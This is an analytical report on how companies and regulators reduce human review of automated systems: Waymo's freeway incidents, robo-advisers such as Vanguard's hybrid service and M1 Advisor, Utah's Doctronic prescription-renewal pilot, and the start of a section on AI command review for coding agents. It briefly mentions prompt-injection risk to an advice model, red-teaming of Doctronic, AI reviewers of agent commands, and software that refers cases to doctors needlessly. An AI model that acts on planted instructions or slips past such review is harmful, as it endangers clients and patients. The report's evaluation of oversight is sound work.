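In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, reported 13 such incidents. In late May the company suspended freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, saying its software needed to improve in construction zones. A day earlier, it had stopped all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars had driven into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

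Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed the problem in advance, because they don't include a car that drives past a row of cones and hits nothing, however close it came to a worker. The same gap affects city driving. A Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, according to a news report carried by thevergetoday.pages.dev, which adds that such delays rarely appear in the data that companies send to the federal government.

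In June Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA covering more than 3,800 cars, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*. The cars had to stay off freeways until they received a software update. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that freeway rides resumed in late July, after Waymo said it had updated the software and made other improvements. According to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas by November.

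On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo came upon a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, by Potter, reports that the Waymo tried to pass the patrol cars and video showed an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

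On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any California freeway, but left its permission for other streets in place. The order became public on November 17. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. This had continued despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents on May 18.

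Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed its performance, although the DMV has no authority outside California. It continued its service on ordinary streets, with more than half a million trips a week, and kept testing on freeways with trained employees at the wheel.

Waymo deserves some credit for the wider pause, since it gave up business without a regulator ordering it to. The pause was also logical, because a fault in the cars' shared software can appear wherever they drive and make several fail together. On Route 101, for example, three cars made the same mistake at the same closure.

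The absence of injuries is weak evidence of safety. Even if nobody was hurt in the 13 spring incidents either, that makes only 14 events without an injury, counting Route 101 as one. Solving (1 − p)^14 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 19%, so the record is consistent with an injury in nearly one incursion in five. The people at risk are workers on foot beside fast-moving cars.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. The most useful figure for checking that description would be the share of active freeway closures that Waymo's cars entered, before and after the summer update, because a count of incidents can't settle the question. A low share after the update would support the description, while a high share would suggest that the update had fixed particular sites or layouts but not the general problem.

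The ban will also make some trips slower and move cars from freeways to streets, where crashes are more frequent per mile. Waymo's safety record on those streets is good enough that the added risk is probably small.

To return to freeways in California, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their domain. This is closer to an evidence gate than anything the state required before the first freeway rides, because the evidence must be about the new condition itself. The DMV has not announced a figure Waymo must meet, and in mid-November it had given no date for a decision.

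## Robo-advice: human advisers added, then removed

Several automated investment advice companies started with software alone and added human advisers once the business was running, whereas Waymo started with employees in its cars and removed them later. Some newer advice firms are now removing their human advisers or launching without any.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

A robo-adviser is a service that uses software to choose and manage a client's investments. A new client fills in a questionnaire about their age, income, savings, when they will need the money and how they would react to a loss. The software turns the answers into a risk score, which determines which of a few ready-made portfolios the client gets. These portfolios usually consist of cheap index funds.

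Many services use elaborations of a textbook formula for the share of savings to put in stocks:

w = μ / (γ × σ²)

Here μ is the return stocks are expected to earn above that of a safe investment, σ is how much that return varies from year to year, and γ is the client's aversion to risk. If μ is 5% and σ is 16%, a client with a γ of 3 gets 65% in stocks and a client with a γ of 5 gets 39%. The company estimates μ and σ, but γ comes from the questionnaire, so a client who misunderstands a question can get the wrong portfolio even though the software works as designed.

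The software then keeps the portfolio close to its target, without anyone having to approve individual trades. Suppose a client has $6,000 in stocks and $4,000 in bonds, and stocks rise by 30%. Stocks are now worth $7,800 out of $11,800, or 66%, so the software sells $720 of stocks and buys bonds to get back to 60%. It usually does this when the portfolio drifts past a set threshold. Some services also move clients gradually from stocks to bonds as they age, along a schedule called a glide path.

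### Who added people, and when

Betterment opened to the public in 2010 with software alone and began offering human financial planners in January 2017. Two months later, Schwab added a hybrid tier that combined its software with human planners, but it later closed the tier. Vanguard began with hybrid advice, in which software manages the portfolio and a human adviser deals with the client, and launched a software-only service five years later. Wealthfront never added advisers.

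| Company | Software only | With a human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Betterment | 2010; 0.25% a year from 2017, no minimum | January 2017; 0.40% with at least $100,000, or 0.50% with at least $250,000 |
| Vanguard | 2020; about 0.15%, $3,000 minimum | 2015; 0.30%, $50,000 minimum |
| Wealthfront | 2011; 0.25%, $500 minimum since 2015 | none |
| Schwab | March 2015; no advisory fee, $5,000 minimum | March 2017; 0.28%, $25,000 minimum; $300 plus $30 a month from 2019; later closed |

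Hybrid services were still gaining popularity in early 2026, according to *Robos That Come With a Human Touch*, a Kiplinger review of several of them (Huang, 2026).

The minimums follow from the cost of advisers' time. A client with $50,000 at Vanguard pays $150 a year, which buys few hours of a qualified adviser's time. Employing advisers therefore limits which users a firm can afford to admit, and a firm that removes them can widen scope on both dimensions at once.

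### What Vanguard's advisers did

According to Brookings' *Robo-advice*, the human in a hybrid service explains what the algorithm does and helps with related decisions, such as whether to open a retirement account. Companies offer hybrid services to attract people who don't trust an algorithm alone.

The best evidence on whether it works comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), which used records of about 55,000 Vanguard clients from January 2014 to March 2018. One of its five authors worked for Vanguard. The software drew up each client's plan and portfolio, and the client then had to book a call with an adviser. Vanguard assigned advisers based on who was free and how many clients each already had, not on how good they were, so the assignment was close to random.

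The researchers sorted advisers by the share of their clients who stayed with the service. For each client they calculated this share from the adviser's other clients, so that a person's own decision to leave couldn't affect the adviser's rating. Advisers above the median counted as high-retention. These are the percentages of clients who quit in a month:

| Stock market in the previous month | Low-retention adviser | High-retention adviser | Difference |
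|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 0.37% | 0.28% | 23% lower |
| Fell | 0.51% | 0.30% | 41% lower |

A falling market made clients of low-retention advisers much more likely to leave, but had little effect on other advisers' clients. A later version of the study, *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025), measured performance by each client's own average return since joining. By that measure, the gap was 24% when returns were positive and about 31% when they were negative, so the size of the effect in bad times depends on how performance is measured.

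High-retention advisers spent more time with their clients, 133 minutes a year compared with 115, mostly because they scheduled more meetings themselves. They did this in good times, while low-retention advisers had more contact with clients after losses, when it was apparently too late to reassure all of them. In exit surveys, clients who left low-retention advisers were more likely to say that they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the service's methods.

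The advisers had virtually no effect on the portfolios. The algorithm chose the investments, and clients of different advisers had much the same holdings and returns once the researchers adjusted for age or the share invested in stocks. The advisers' job was to explain and reassure, whereas the clinicians in Utah's prescription trial check the software's decisions. Some Vanguard advisers may still have caught a mistaken answer in a questionnaire. The study can't rule this out because it compares advisers only with each other, and their clients' portfolios would look alike if every adviser caught the same share of mistakes.

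Reassurance can still protect a client, because someone who sells everything in a crash may lose more than a mediocre algorithm would ever cost them. But clients who left Vanguard's service did not necessarily sell, and many kept their accounts and managed the money themselves. A low quit rate is clearly good for Vanguard and probably good for most clients, but it is very weak evidence of whether the software was right.

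### When bankers could overrule the software

Vanguard's advisers left the portfolio to the algorithm. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested an arrangement in which humans had the final say. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans.

The researchers first built a machine-learning model that produced advice on these loans. They showed its advice to the bank's own advisers, who could change it. The advisers changed the advice significantly, but its average quality did not fall. Earlier studies, by contrast, had often found that doctors, judges and other professionals made an algorithm's output worse by discounting it.

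The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made initial investment decisions, received advice, and then made final ones. The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups. The first group got the model's advice, labelled as coming from an AI. The second got advice that bankers had finalised, labelled as a joint product of banker and AI. The third got the same finalised advice, labelled as coming from a human.

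Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's advice, especially on riskier loans, and earned more as a result. They followed the joint advice no more closely than the advice labelled as human, which suggests that they did not place extra value on combining the two kinds of judgement. A further online experiment suggested that people followed the joint advice because of emotional trust in its source, and found no evidence that they thought it was more accurate.

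So even a human who can overrule the software may mainly make customers more willing to accept its advice. This helps customers when the advice is good, as it was here, but would make bad advice more harmful. In the harm formula, the human may do little to raise the catch rate c, while increasing the number of people who act on each error.

### What US examiners found

If the advisers weren't checking the algorithms, someone else at the firm had to. In November 2021, examiners at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported on inspections of firms that gave automated advice. According to NAPA, an association of retirement-plan advisers, nearly all the firms received a letter listing deficiencies. Most had inadequate compliance programmes, and many did not test whether their platforms' advice suited clients' objectives. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Spotlight on Robo-Advisers* (2021) adds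 that some firms' written policies did not include checking that the algorithms performed as intended.

A deficiency letter does not establish that clients lost money. SEC examiners find something to correct at most of the advisers they visit, including traditional ones, and some of the problems concerned advertising or paperwork. The lack of testing is harder to excuse, because an old-fashioned robo-adviser is easy to test. A questionnaire with ten questions and five possible answers to each has 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations of answers. A computer can run them all and flag, for example, any 80-year-old with low risk tolerance who is assigned only stocks.

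The SEC's enforcement cases show what can go wrong without such checks. In 2018, it fined Wealthfront $250,000 over tax-loss harvesting, in which software sells investments that have lost value to reduce the client's tax bill. Wealthfront had told clients that it monitored their accounts for repurchases that could cancel the tax benefit, but it had not. In 2023, Betterment agreed to pay $9 million over a similar service. Between 2016 and 2019, it had switched from scanning accounts every day to every other day without properly telling clients, and coding errors had stopped the software from harvesting some losses. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits. Betterment had human planners for most of that period, but planners advising clients by phone are unlikely to notice trades that the software failed to make.

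In the largest case, three Schwab companies paid $187 million in 2022. Schwab had advertised its robo-adviser as free of advisory fees but did not tell clients that the cash it kept in their portfolios would reduce their returns under most market conditions. Schwab's bank earned money by lending out that cash. Because this was a business decision, testing whether the code ran correctly would not have revealed it.

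The SEC has since changed one relevant rule and dropped a proposal for another, neither of which set an error rate that an algorithm had to meet. Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) reports that some firms had misused an exemption that lets internet-only advisers of any size register with the SEC instead of with individual states. In 2024 the SEC tightened the exemption to require firms using it to give all their advice through a working interactive website. In 2023 it had proposed making firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that guides investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

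### M1 Advisor: no adviser, but no trading either

On October 6, 2026, the investing app M1 launched M1 Advisor, which gives personal investment advice using language models. Cohen (2026), in *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away*, reports that the service has no minimum balance and no advisory fee until the end of 2027, though M1 charges clients with less than $10,000 a platform fee of $3 a month. The advisory company had registered 11,400 accounts with $1.48 billion in assets by October 1, an average of about $130,000 per account. It has 14 employees, none of whom gives investment advice.

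A client first fills in a questionnaire, much as with an older robo-adviser, and can then ask questions in a chat. The system looks up the client's account data and recommends what to buy, sell or hold. M1's chief executive, Brian Barnes, gives the example of a client who asks which shares to sell to cover a tax bill. The client then decides whether to place the trade through M1's brokerage.

M1 Advisory's *Investment Advisory Agreement* (2026) prohibits staff from writing or changing advice for a particular client. Staff may explain how the system works and fix technical problems. They also review system logs, and unusual patterns can trigger a human review, but nobody checks accounts client by client. The system can read account data but can't trade, transfer or withdraw anything.

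| Dimension | Wealthfront | Vanguard's hybrid service | M1 Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | questionnaire and preset portfolios | preset portfolios, with a person for other questions | open questions about investments and other finances |
| Users admitted | $500 minimum | $50,000 minimum | no minimum, but an M1 brokerage account |
| Actions allowed | trades by itself | trades by itself | recommends only |
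| Human supervision | staff oversee the software | an adviser for clients, who leaves the portfolio to the software | staff review logs; the client approves each trade |

Unlike Vanguard's hybrid service, M1 Advisor has no human adviser and accepts people with small balances. Its software also answers a much wider range of questions. But it must ask customers before trading, which robo-advisers have not had to do since 2010.

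The ban on trading prevents an attacker from emptying an account by tricking the model with a planted instruction, and prevents a sudden fault from selling thousands of clients' shares at once. It does much less about ordinary bad advice. If 80% of clients follow a mistaken recommendation, the ban prevents only a fifth of the harm. The bank experiment suggests that people follow advice from an AI less readily than advice a human has endorsed, which would protect them from its mistakes but also mean they benefit less when it is right.

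With the adviser gone, the client is the only person who looks at a recommendation before it takes effect. M1 Advisory warns clients that the models may invent facts and tells them to verify any that matter to a decision. But Barnes told Cohen that M1 Advisor is meant to be its clients' primary source of financial advice, and that he doesn't expect most of them to have a human adviser too. People who need that much help often won't be able to tell when the advice is wrong.

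Experience won't teach them quickly either. Suppose that poor advice costs a client 1% a year, and that luck moves the client's return by about 5 percentage points in a typical year relative to a sensible alternative. To distinguish the loss from bad luck at the usual 95% standard, the client would need about

(2 × 5 / 1)² = 100 years

of results. Over 30 years, the same 1% would reduce the final balance by about a quarter. A clean record of complaints is therefore almost no evidence that financial advice is good. The company has to examine the advice itself, preferably by having qualified people grade a random sample.

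Language models make that examination harder. M1 Advisory acknowledges that the same question may produce different recommendations at different times, even if the client's circumstances haven't changed. Clients can also phrase questions however they like, so tests can't cover every input as they could with a fixed questionnaire. M1 may change the underlying models without telling clients. Reviewing unusual patterns could catch a sudden change in the advice, but might miss an error the system had made consistently from the start.

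M1 has some of the controls that SEC examiners found missing in 2021. Barnes says that the company scores each new model or version for accuracy, suitability and compliance before release, and monitors it afterwards. This could serve as an evidence gate if a low score stopped the release, but the controls that M1 Advisory lists for clients don't include a minimum score. Cohen cites research by Saturn, which sells software to advisers, in which mainstream AI models failed to answer financial questions correctly 57% of the time. That figure can't replace a score for M1 Advisor, which may do considerably better because it has M1's account data and compliance rules.

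The best argument for M1 Advisor is that it could serve people whom human advisers don't. Barnes says that wealth managers often require $1 million or more because a family with $100,000 isn't profitable. For that family, the alternative to M1 Advisor may be a general chatbot or no advice at all. M1 also accepts a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's best interest. Even an imperfect system could leave such clients better off, but showing this would require comparing it with what they would otherwise have done.

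The internet-adviser exemption gives M1 another reason to keep its staff from advising clients. M1 registered under the exemption, so a staff member who improved a client's recommendation by phone could put that registration at risk. M1 is probably large enough to register with the SEC in the ordinary way, but a smaller start-up might not be. A rule meant to exclude companies that aren't really internet advisers therefore also discourages such a start-up from having people review individual advice.

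Astor, one of M1's competitors, connects to a client's existing brokerage account and sends advice by text message for $15 a month, according to Roberts (2026), *A startup called Astor plugs into your brokerage account*.

### Range plans to remove its advisers

M1 Advisor launched without human advisers. Range, a Virginia firm that manages about $700 million, has roughly 25, and its chief executive, Fahad Hassan, said in March 2026 that it would eliminate them over the next one to three years, perhaps keeping some for very rich clients. InvestmentNews' *RIA startup Range plans to eliminate its advisor workforce* (2026) quotes him as saying that Range hired advisers to learn how they think and built software tools for them. About six months before the interview, Range had AI start using those tools too.

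Range is well placed to collect the evidence that a wider launch needs. If its advisers reviewed the AI's recommendations before clients saw them, the company could record how often they corrected the AI and how serious its errors were. Hassan instead gave a period of years, without a standard of evidence for the AI to meet. Range also says its AI scored 95% on practice questions for the exam that US financial planners take. That is a respectable result, but exam questions include all the relevant facts, and a good adviser often has to find out what the client forgot to mention.

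Critics mainly doubt the business plan. In InvestmentNews' *Range reiterates plan to eliminate human advisors in favor of AI* (2026), the financial-planning commentators Ben Henry-Moreland and Michael Kitces ask whether clients will still pay roughly $3,000 to $10,000 a year without human advisers. Firms with human advisers often keep 95% or more of their clients each year. If the same share of clients leaves every year, the average client stays for 1 / (1 − r) years, where r is the retention rate. That is 20 years at 95% retention and five at 80%, so at the lower rate each client would pay a quarter as much in total fees.

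The Vanguard study gives some support to this worry, since clients were more likely to stay with some advisers than others even though the software did the investing. Range may therefore keep a few human advisers for commercial reasons, but that wouldn't make the advice safer unless they also reviewed it.

### Britain prepares for AI that can act

Limits on trading like M1's may not stay common for long. In January 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to study how AI would change consumer finance. *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), the FCA's introduction to the resulting July 6 report, predicts that AI will go beyond assisting people and "initiate transactions, and execute decisions within agreed parameters". Older robo-advisers already trade on their own, but only to maintain a preset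 portfolio. A language model allowed to trade on its own could act on any of the recommendations it now only makes.

There is some demand for AI that acts by itself within goals its users have set. FCA research found that a fifth of people, equivalent to 11 million British adults, were likely to use it, according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase of AI-driven change*. They also worried about trust and control, and saying you are likely to use a product is weaker evidence of demand than using it.

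Mills made seven recommendations, including that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous systems and adapt its rules. He considers the existing rules broadly sound but likely to come under strain as AI gains autonomy, according to CMS's *The Mills Review* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) says the FCA is keeping its two main tools. The Consumer Duty requires firms to work towards good outcomes for customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable for what their firms do. Both give firms a reason to test an AI adviser before letting it trade, but leave them to decide how much testing is enough.

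The FCA also planned to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026, and to review within three to six months (by early January 2027 at the latest) which activities need its authorisation. The review could matter a great deal for advice, because people can already ask a general chatbot what to do with their savings, and its maker may not owe them the duties of an authorised firm. The FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer spoke about AI at a Bloomberg policy event on October 16 (Rusu (2026), in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*).

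## AI prescription renewals in Utah: a published schedule for removing the doctor

Utah has published a schedule for removing doctors from prescription renewals, with a number of reviewed cases for each stage, whereas Range gave only a span of years for removing its advisers.

Matt Pavelle and the surgeon Adam Oskowitz founded Doctronic in 2023. Its chatbot discusses health with users for free, and a video visit with a doctor costs $39. The law lets only licensed professionals prescribe, so the company needed a waiver before its software could renew prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can grant such waivers jointly with the agency that regulates the field. Under Doctronic's waiver, the state's licensing division takes no action against the company over the renewals as long as the company follows the agreed plan. Patients can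 still sue if the software harms them.

The parties signed the agreement in October 2025. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), the service went live in mid-December, and Utah announced it on January 6, 2026. The original list had 192 drugs (most accounts round this to 190) for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and injectables.

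### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The procedure is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed. A patient creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification service. The software also checks that the patient is physically in Utah, according to TownLift's *Utah’s new health pilot puts AI in charge of some prescription refills* (2026). The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the verified identity. If it can't, the process stops and the patient gets an email address for technical support.

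The software next looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network that records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests the patient should have had.

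If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software recommends a renewal, which goes to the pharmacy labeled as coming from an AI system. During the first phase, a doctor has to approve each renewal before it goes out. Cases that are complex, fall outside the guidelines or contain conflicting information also go to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any time. The charge is $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

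These checks protect well against fraud and mix-ups, but less well when a patient's health has changed without the patient noticing. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but it has no blood pressure readings or laboratory results. A patient on the diabetes drug metformin, for example, may not know that their kidneys are working less well, which doctors need to know before they renew the drug. Doctronic also doesn't alert the patient's regular doctor to the renewal, though it does appear in Surescripts.

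### What the number 250 counts

The signed agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | first 250 | every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | next 1,000 | every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | all later patients | a monthly sample of 5–10% |

News reports often leave out the second phase and go straight from 250 cases to a 10% sample. They also disagree about what the 250 refers to. Nolan (2026) reported in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and Dinsmore gives a similar account, but the agreement refers to the first 250 patients across all listed drugs.

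Utah has since adopted something close to the version reported in the press. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the Office still has to approve the move to the second phase.

This is a substantial improvement, because the drugs on the list carry very different risks. Only five of the original 192 were in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients had requested every drug equally often, six or seven of the first 250 renewals would have been for one of those five. Even if all of them had gone well, so few cases could not have ruled out a failure rate above one in three. If the new groups match the nine classes in the agreement, Doctronic needs 2,250 reviewed prescriptions to move the whole list into the second phase.

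Completing a set number of cases doesn't show that the software performs well enough to loosen the restrictions. Doctronic's agreement names things to measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them, so the Office decides how much agreement is enough. Utah did better with its second company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

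### From 99.2% to 91%

Before the launch, Doctronic said that its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. The figure comes from a study that both founders co-authored, and it is the share of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the software's treatment plan aligned with the doctor's. The software's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of visits, so in at least 18% the plans aligned even though the diagnoses differed, which suggests that alignment was a fairly loose standard. The study also didn't test renewals. Deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months is a different task from deciding what to do about a new complaint.

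In May 2026, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The software sent the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors thought this was right in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in 31%.

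Overall agreement was therefore

0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 = 0.85

or 85% of all requests. The two kinds of disagreement have different consequences, however. The overly cautious cases, about 9% of requests, cost patients some time. The renewals that a doctor did not approve at first, about 6% of requests, are the ones that could cause harm once nobody checks before dispatch.

In those cases the doctor asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the request. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97%, which means the second doctor sided with the software in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. But the second doctor saw only disputed cases, so the extra review could only raise the figure. A second review of the undisputed renewals might have produced some objections.

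The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the 9% disagreement is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors, and no software could match all of them. But the doctors judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about something important, the doctor might not know about it either. The agreement rate shows whether the software drew reasonable conclusions from its information, but it is much weaker evidence that the information was complete.

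The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, criticised the pilot in March for having no plans for an independent evaluation. The Office has since started one, which includes having a third party validate the company's data. That should show whether Doctronic's doctors graded its software too leniently. The evaluators would also have to check the chatbot's interviews against patients' full medical records, or follow up with the patients, to find out whether it missed anything.

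Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors had found it overly cautious. If the software had approved every request in that category, its approval rate would have risen from 72% to about 81%. This would save patients time, but all the added approvals would be cases the software currently treats as doubtful. The agreement rate from the first five months would also come from an older, more cautious version.

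### What 250 clean cases would show

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. If a group of drugs completes its 250 prescriptions without a reported serious incident, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, by the rule of three. Doctronic told Nolan that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. At a rate of 1.2%, 240 people would be seriously harmed in 20,000 renewals.

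The true rate is probably far lower, because these patients already take the drugs and most of the drugs are fairly safe. But the 1.2% applies only to renewals that a doctor approved, so the doctors' corrections are better evidence about the software alone. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement with a published scoring method, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that none of the early cases rated higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are more reassuring than the absence of incidents, although they also rely on the company's analysis.

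An outside team tested the system by attacking it and found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely, and that hard stops would keep the software from dispensing controlled substances.

The second phase is a good idea because it tests the software without a doctor's prior approval, while doctors still review every decision afterward. A thousand renewals without serious harm would lower the upper bound on the rate of serious harm to 0.3%. But a patient may already have taken the wrong drug by the time the doctor sees the case.

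In the third phase, rare errors become hard to find. If the software makes a serious error in one in 1,000 renewals, reviewers who check 100 renewals a month will probably need about seven months to find the first one. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal an error sooner, but only if someone connected the harm to the renewal.

### Access to medicine and the medical board's objection

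Supporters of the pilot point out that running out of medicine also harms people. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem is due to difficulty getting the prescription. Taken literally, that is 37,500 deaths a year, or roughly 375 in Utah, which has about 1% of the country's population.

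Doctronic could prevent only some of those deaths, because Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) adds that patients need internet access and a photograph of an earlier label, and that the service does not solve the problem for people who discover at the pharmacy that they have no refills left. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of the benefit measurements for the later phases.

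On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor reconsiders the dose, looks for side effects and new interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment could spend years on outdated treatment. The members also complained that they learned of the pilot only after it was running.

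State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, a doctor was still approving every renewal, and the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This is a good answer to the demand for an immediate halt, because the first phase differs little from an ordinary telehealth service, but it doesn't address the objection to the later phases, when renewals will no longer require a doctor's approval.

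The same difficulty affects the state's decision about medical records. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered allowing a renewal only if Doctronic could obtain the patient's health record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The Office decided to recommend these steps to patients but not require them. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is for. The Office also noted that busy clinics often approve refills with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone.

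Comparing the software with ordinary practice is fairer than comparing it with an ideal doctor. But the Office acknowledged that past records matter most in long-term illness, and Doctronic's patients have long-term illnesses. The Office also said a requirement would add little, partly because of the doctor's review in the first phase, so it should reconsider the requirement before that review ends.

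The Office did take some of the doctors' concerns seriously. It proposed screening questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners, a doctor's visit at around 90 days, and current laboratory results on file. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service disclaiming the company's liability for malpractice. Utah has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

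Other critics worry about what patients lose when renewals no longer require an appointment. The article in JAMA Health Forum points out that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check for other health problems. Doctronic limits how many times in a row a patient can renew, which preserves some of those visits. N. Lance Downing, a doctor at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive that he did not consider renewals a particularly risky task for AI. He was more concerned that software might become the default for poorer patients while wealthier ones kept their doctors.

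### More companies, more tasks

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor and a member of Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk, but she warns of scope creep. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), she says people approve one use of AI and then "pretty quickly, we end up admitting a much larger presence of AI in healthcare".

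Utah's programme has already grown. Besides Legion, the state has authorised August AI to renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness to assess patients and deliver physical therapy exercises, and Nolla Health to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and other topical drugs for it. Nolla's software can therefore start a treatment, which Doctronic's is not allowed to do. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

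Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, also hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, and to prescribe for strep throat and urinary infections. The company has held talks about moving into Arizona and Wyoming. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

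Utah requires separate evidence from Nolla because Doctronic's results don't show that software can diagnose acne. Two doctors must approve each of Nolla's first prescriptions. To loosen that requirement, the company must show at least 95% agreement with doctors over hundreds of cases, with no missed conditions that should have stopped the software. This is a new restricted launch with its own evidence requirement, so it isn't scope creep in the sense used here. Mello's concern still applies to the programme as a whole, because AI could come to handle a large share of routine care through a series of pilots that each seemed modest.

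Doctronic's limits have not loosened so far, and some have tightened. The list of drugs is shorter, and each group of drugs now needs its own record. About seven months into the pilot, doctors were still approving every renewal, although the company had said in July that it expected to fully automate refills soon. It is unclear whether the Office was holding the company back because of its results or whether too few patients had used the service. Doctronic's 91% would fail the standard Utah set for Legion, and so would the 97%, if the state measured agreement the same way.

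Utah's approval matters more because no federal agency is checking the same step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally oversees medical technology, while states oversee medical professionals. Doctronic considers its software part of the practice of medicine, and its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA's procedure for planned changes to medical software could cover the kind of tuning Oskowitz described, but it applies only to products the agency regulates as medical devices.

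Doctronic's 12-month waiver ran until October 2026. It continues only if the Office decides to extend it, and the Office does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

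## Coding agents: from approving every command to approval by default

AI coding agents asked programmers for permission before each risky step, which gave the programmers a role like that of Utah's reviewing doctors, but many stopped reviewing the steps. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic made a second AI model the default reviewer of commands for most subscribers to its coding agent, Claude Code. Users can still choose to review the commands themselves.

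### From suggesting code to running commands

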